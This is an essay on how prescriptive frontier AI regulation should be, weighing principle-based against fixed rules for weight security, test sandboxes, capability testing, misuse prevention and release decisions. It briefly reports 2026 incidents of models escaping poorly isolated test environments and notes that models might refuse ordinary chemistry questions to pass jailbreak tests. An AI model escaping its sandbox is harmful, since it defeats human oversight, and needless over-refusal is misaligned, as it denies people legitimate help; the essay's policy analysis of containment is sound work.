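It is still largely true that risks from frontier AI change quickly and that people understand them poorly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years. But RAND has described in detail how model weights could be stolen, and the test incidents of 2026 showed fairly precisely how a model gets out of a badly isolated environment.

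The second assumption, that many safety practices are still immature, also holds better for some practices than for others. Tests for dangerous abilities are still immature, but security is much less so, because companies can draw on decades of experience, at least in defending against ordinary criminals.

Third, Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, because they have full access to their models and can pay the highest salaries. That remains plausible for training and testing methods, but less so for security and weapons, where OpenAI itself says the US government has classified intelligence and expertise that no company can replicate. Schuett and colleagues also worry that fixed rules would discourage developers from inventing better practices. An exception like the customized approach in PCI DSS could reduce that problem.

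The fourth assumption is that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest. Events have strengthened this assumption, most clearly when Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally. Schuett and colleagues admit that its implications are less clear. A company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also game a rule, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to run cleaner during emissions tests. A rule is easier to game when it measures a stand-in for the danger, such as a benchmark score, than when it concerns the safeguard itself, such as how many employees can copy the weights.

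The fifth assumption, that regulators lack expertise and information, is less true than it was. ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) cites agreements from May 2026 under which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for national security risks. The EU's AI Office can now demand information too. But the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that CAISI has no legal authority to regulate, so the American officials who know most about the models can't order changes to them.

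The sixth assumption is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues consider judging practices "significantly easier". This is the weakest of the seven assumptions and the one their plan depends on most. Supervisors approved the German banks' models, and the Ministry of Defence accepted the Nimrod safety case. In AI, the two tasks often require the same missing knowledge. An official who doesn't know how often a model's chemical-weapons safeguards can be allowed to fail can't tell whether a developer's answer is right. The official can still catch sloppy reasoning or ask why one developer's margin is half of another's, which is useful but falls well short of establishing that the risk is acceptable.

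Finally, Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers are rich enough to cope with uncertain rules. They are, even though the uncertainty is now considerable. According to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Both companies survived, but a company can also cope with an ambiguous requirement by reading it in its own favour, which leaves the public to bear the consequences. OpenAI's critics said it did this with its framework's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

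Together, the assumptions support starting with principles for capability tests and release decisions, but they give little reason to delay rules on basic security.

### Is AI too varied for fixed rules?

Coglianese and Crum go further than Schuett and colleagues and would rely mainly on management-based regulation permanently. They compare fixed rules to guardrails along a road, and management duties to a leash that gives a dog room to explore while someone holds the other end. A regulator writing a fixed rule needs a fairly stable group of products whose problems have known causes. AI doesn't meet these conditions, because the same model may be used to write software, advise patients and talk to teenagers, and its developer may change it within weeks.

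A sensible-looking rule can fail. For example, if a law bans AI developers from using any data on race, a model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes, which often correlate with race, and the ban may stop the developer from checking whether it does. A duty to look for discrimination and correct it would handle this better.

Their position is less absolute than the metaphor suggests. They accept targeted rules where the right response is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details when someone asks how to harm themselves. They also want outside audits, because firms may otherwise "go through the motions", and closer supervision of systems with a bad record, possibly including official approval of the firm's plan.

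This argument applies less well to frontier developers because most of the variety is in how people use the models. Before release, the developers all do much the same things. They store weights, run tests and decide whether to go ahead, regardless of whether customers will later use the model for poetry or tax advice. ARI reaches a related conclusion, that regulation should apply to the developer instead of each model, because a system's abilities come from a combination of the underlying model, the software around it and the computing power it uses. Variety is therefore a poor reason to avoid rules on securing the weights, although it is a good reason not to write a rule for every use of AI.

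### Who should write the standard

Advocates of binding rules care more about who writes the rules than about how specific they are. ARI agrees that developers have the deepest technical knowledge and should advise on standards, but adds that "input is different from authorship". It wants a federal minimum because a company that sets its own limit can move it when the limit becomes expensive. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* also calls for binding law, with certified outside auditors and criminal as well as civil penalties, though it would give industry and civil society a role in creating the standards.

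The most serious objection to binding rules is that they become hard to change. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how agency lawyers shape American rules to survive anticipated lawsuits, which can delay the rules or paralyse the agency. It also reports the criticism that technology-specific rules tend to cover too much or too little, as training-compute thresholds now do.

ARI has partial answers. Its whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Senior officials could order an immediate halt to development, internal use or release if the standards missed a danger. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

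Hardening is mostly a reason to keep technical detail out of statutes, and only a weak reason to let developers set their own limits. Developers can also face restrictions without a written standard. In August 2026, ARI said that the administration was regularly blocking releases based on criteria it had not specified. With even a mediocre published rule, a developer would know what it had to do and have something to challenge in court.

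*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a compromise in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that choose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Private bodies could probably update their requirements faster than an agency. But if developers could choose their certifier, the certifiers would have the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors, and the legal protection would remove one of the main risks developers face in relying on a lenient certificate.

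*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recommends that Britain have a flexible regulator that enforces three broad duties, on safety, cybersecurity and transparency. Part of the reasoning concerns the small size of Britain's market rather than technical knowledge. A developer might leave Britain rather than follow rules that no larger country imposes.

### Sorting five requirements

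Schuett and colleagues also offer a method for deciding how specific a requirement should be, which is useful even to someone who doubts their assumptions. The first four questions set an upper limit on detail: how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear which action would reduce it, how much companies need legal certainty, and whether companies' interests match the public's. Four more questions determine whether legislators, a regulator or a standards body should write the detail. These cover each body's expertise, how often and how easily it can revise the text, whose interests it serves, and whether anyone above it can supervise the result.

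The method's answer applies only to the time when it is used, so each requirement also needs a stated reason to reopen it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) uses the aviation standard DO-330 as a model, which specifies the changes that require a software tool to be approved again. The paper argues that AI governance documents should name the events that end their validity, a date after which they need review even if no such event has occurred, and the person responsible for starting the review. Events matter because evidence about AI often loses its value in sudden jumps, as *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) notes, so a smooth decay curve like the one used earlier to compare revision speeds is only a rough guide.

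| Requirement | Fix now | Leave open | Change when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing weights | Coverage of every copy, encryption, strong log-ins, few people with access | The most expensive defences against foreign states | A trial shows that one of those defences works at a bearable cost |
| Isolating test environments | No internet by default, a check before every run, live monitoring | How to build the sandbox | A model gets out by a route the check missed |
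| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Which dangers to test for, when, and what to report | The test methods | Independent testers agree on what a score means |
| Preventing misuse | A pass mark against outside attackers | Filters, training and monitoring methods | Attackers find new methods, or a developer shows that a higher mark is feasible |
| Deciding whether to release | Limits written before testing, some minimum safeguards, a power to halt | The argument that the model is safe enough | Testers can reproduce each other's results and experts agree on the safeguards |

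Schuett and colleagues put security controls in the middle of their scale. The details vary between companies, but national security agencies have long experience of the attackers. Rules on the basic measures for securing weights can now be more specific than that, because RAND's experts largely agreed on those measures and evidence from insurance claims and user accounts supports several of them. A statute should state the duty to secure weights and apply it to every copy. An agency working with the security services should write the details and maintain the list of approved encryption methods.

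Isolating test environments isn't among the nine safety practices that Schuett and colleagues examined, and in 2024 it might have seemed too minor to regulate. It now suits a specific rule better than almost anything else in AI safety, because the danger is clear, software can check for an open connection in seconds, and Anthropic already imposes a similar rule on its testing partners. If a test needs the internet, the developer should have to convince someone outside the team running it that access is necessary, and keep a record of the reasons. A regulator should reopen the rule when models become markedly better at hacking, even if none has escaped, because newer models may be able to break out of a sandbox that contained earlier ones.

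For **testing for dangerous capabilities**, Schuett and colleagues want rules to leave the methods open. Testers have to draw out everything a model can do through careful prompting, extra tools or further training. The techniques that work differ from model to model, and the developer usually knows them best. But they think rules on what the developer must report can already be quite specific. An outside team should also repeat a sample of the tests. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that CAISI could supply shared methods while other officials license and enforce. If a rule does name a specific test, it should also state the score at which the test should be retired, because a test can become too easy for new models as quickly as Cybench did.

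Naming a technique would be most harmful in rules on preventing misuse. For several years, developers taught models to refuse dangerous requests mainly by training them on human ratings of their answers. Schuett and colleagues point to later research suggesting that changing how a model internally represents harmful behaviour may work better. A rule that named the first method could have held back the second. They suggest that standards bodies instead set an objective, such as a level of resistance to jailbreaks. Nobody knows the right level, but a regulator could begin with what at least one developer has achieved, much as ARI would use proven feasibility to inform its minimum without capping it. The test should also measure how many legitimate requests the model refuses, because developers could otherwise pass by making models that refuse ordinary chemistry questions.

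**Deciding whether to release** a model should stay the least prescribed of the five, because experts disagree widely about which safeguards are enough for which abilities, and an error in either direction can do serious harm. The procedure can still be strict. A developer should have to write down which results would stop a release before it sees any, and should not be able to loosen those limits until the decision is made. Anthropic relaxed a security requirement about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, and this rule would have forced it to meet the old requirement or wait. Legal certainty also matters most here, because a delay can cost a developer a lot of money. An official who blocks a release should therefore have to publish the criteria in advance, give reasons and defend the decision in court within days.
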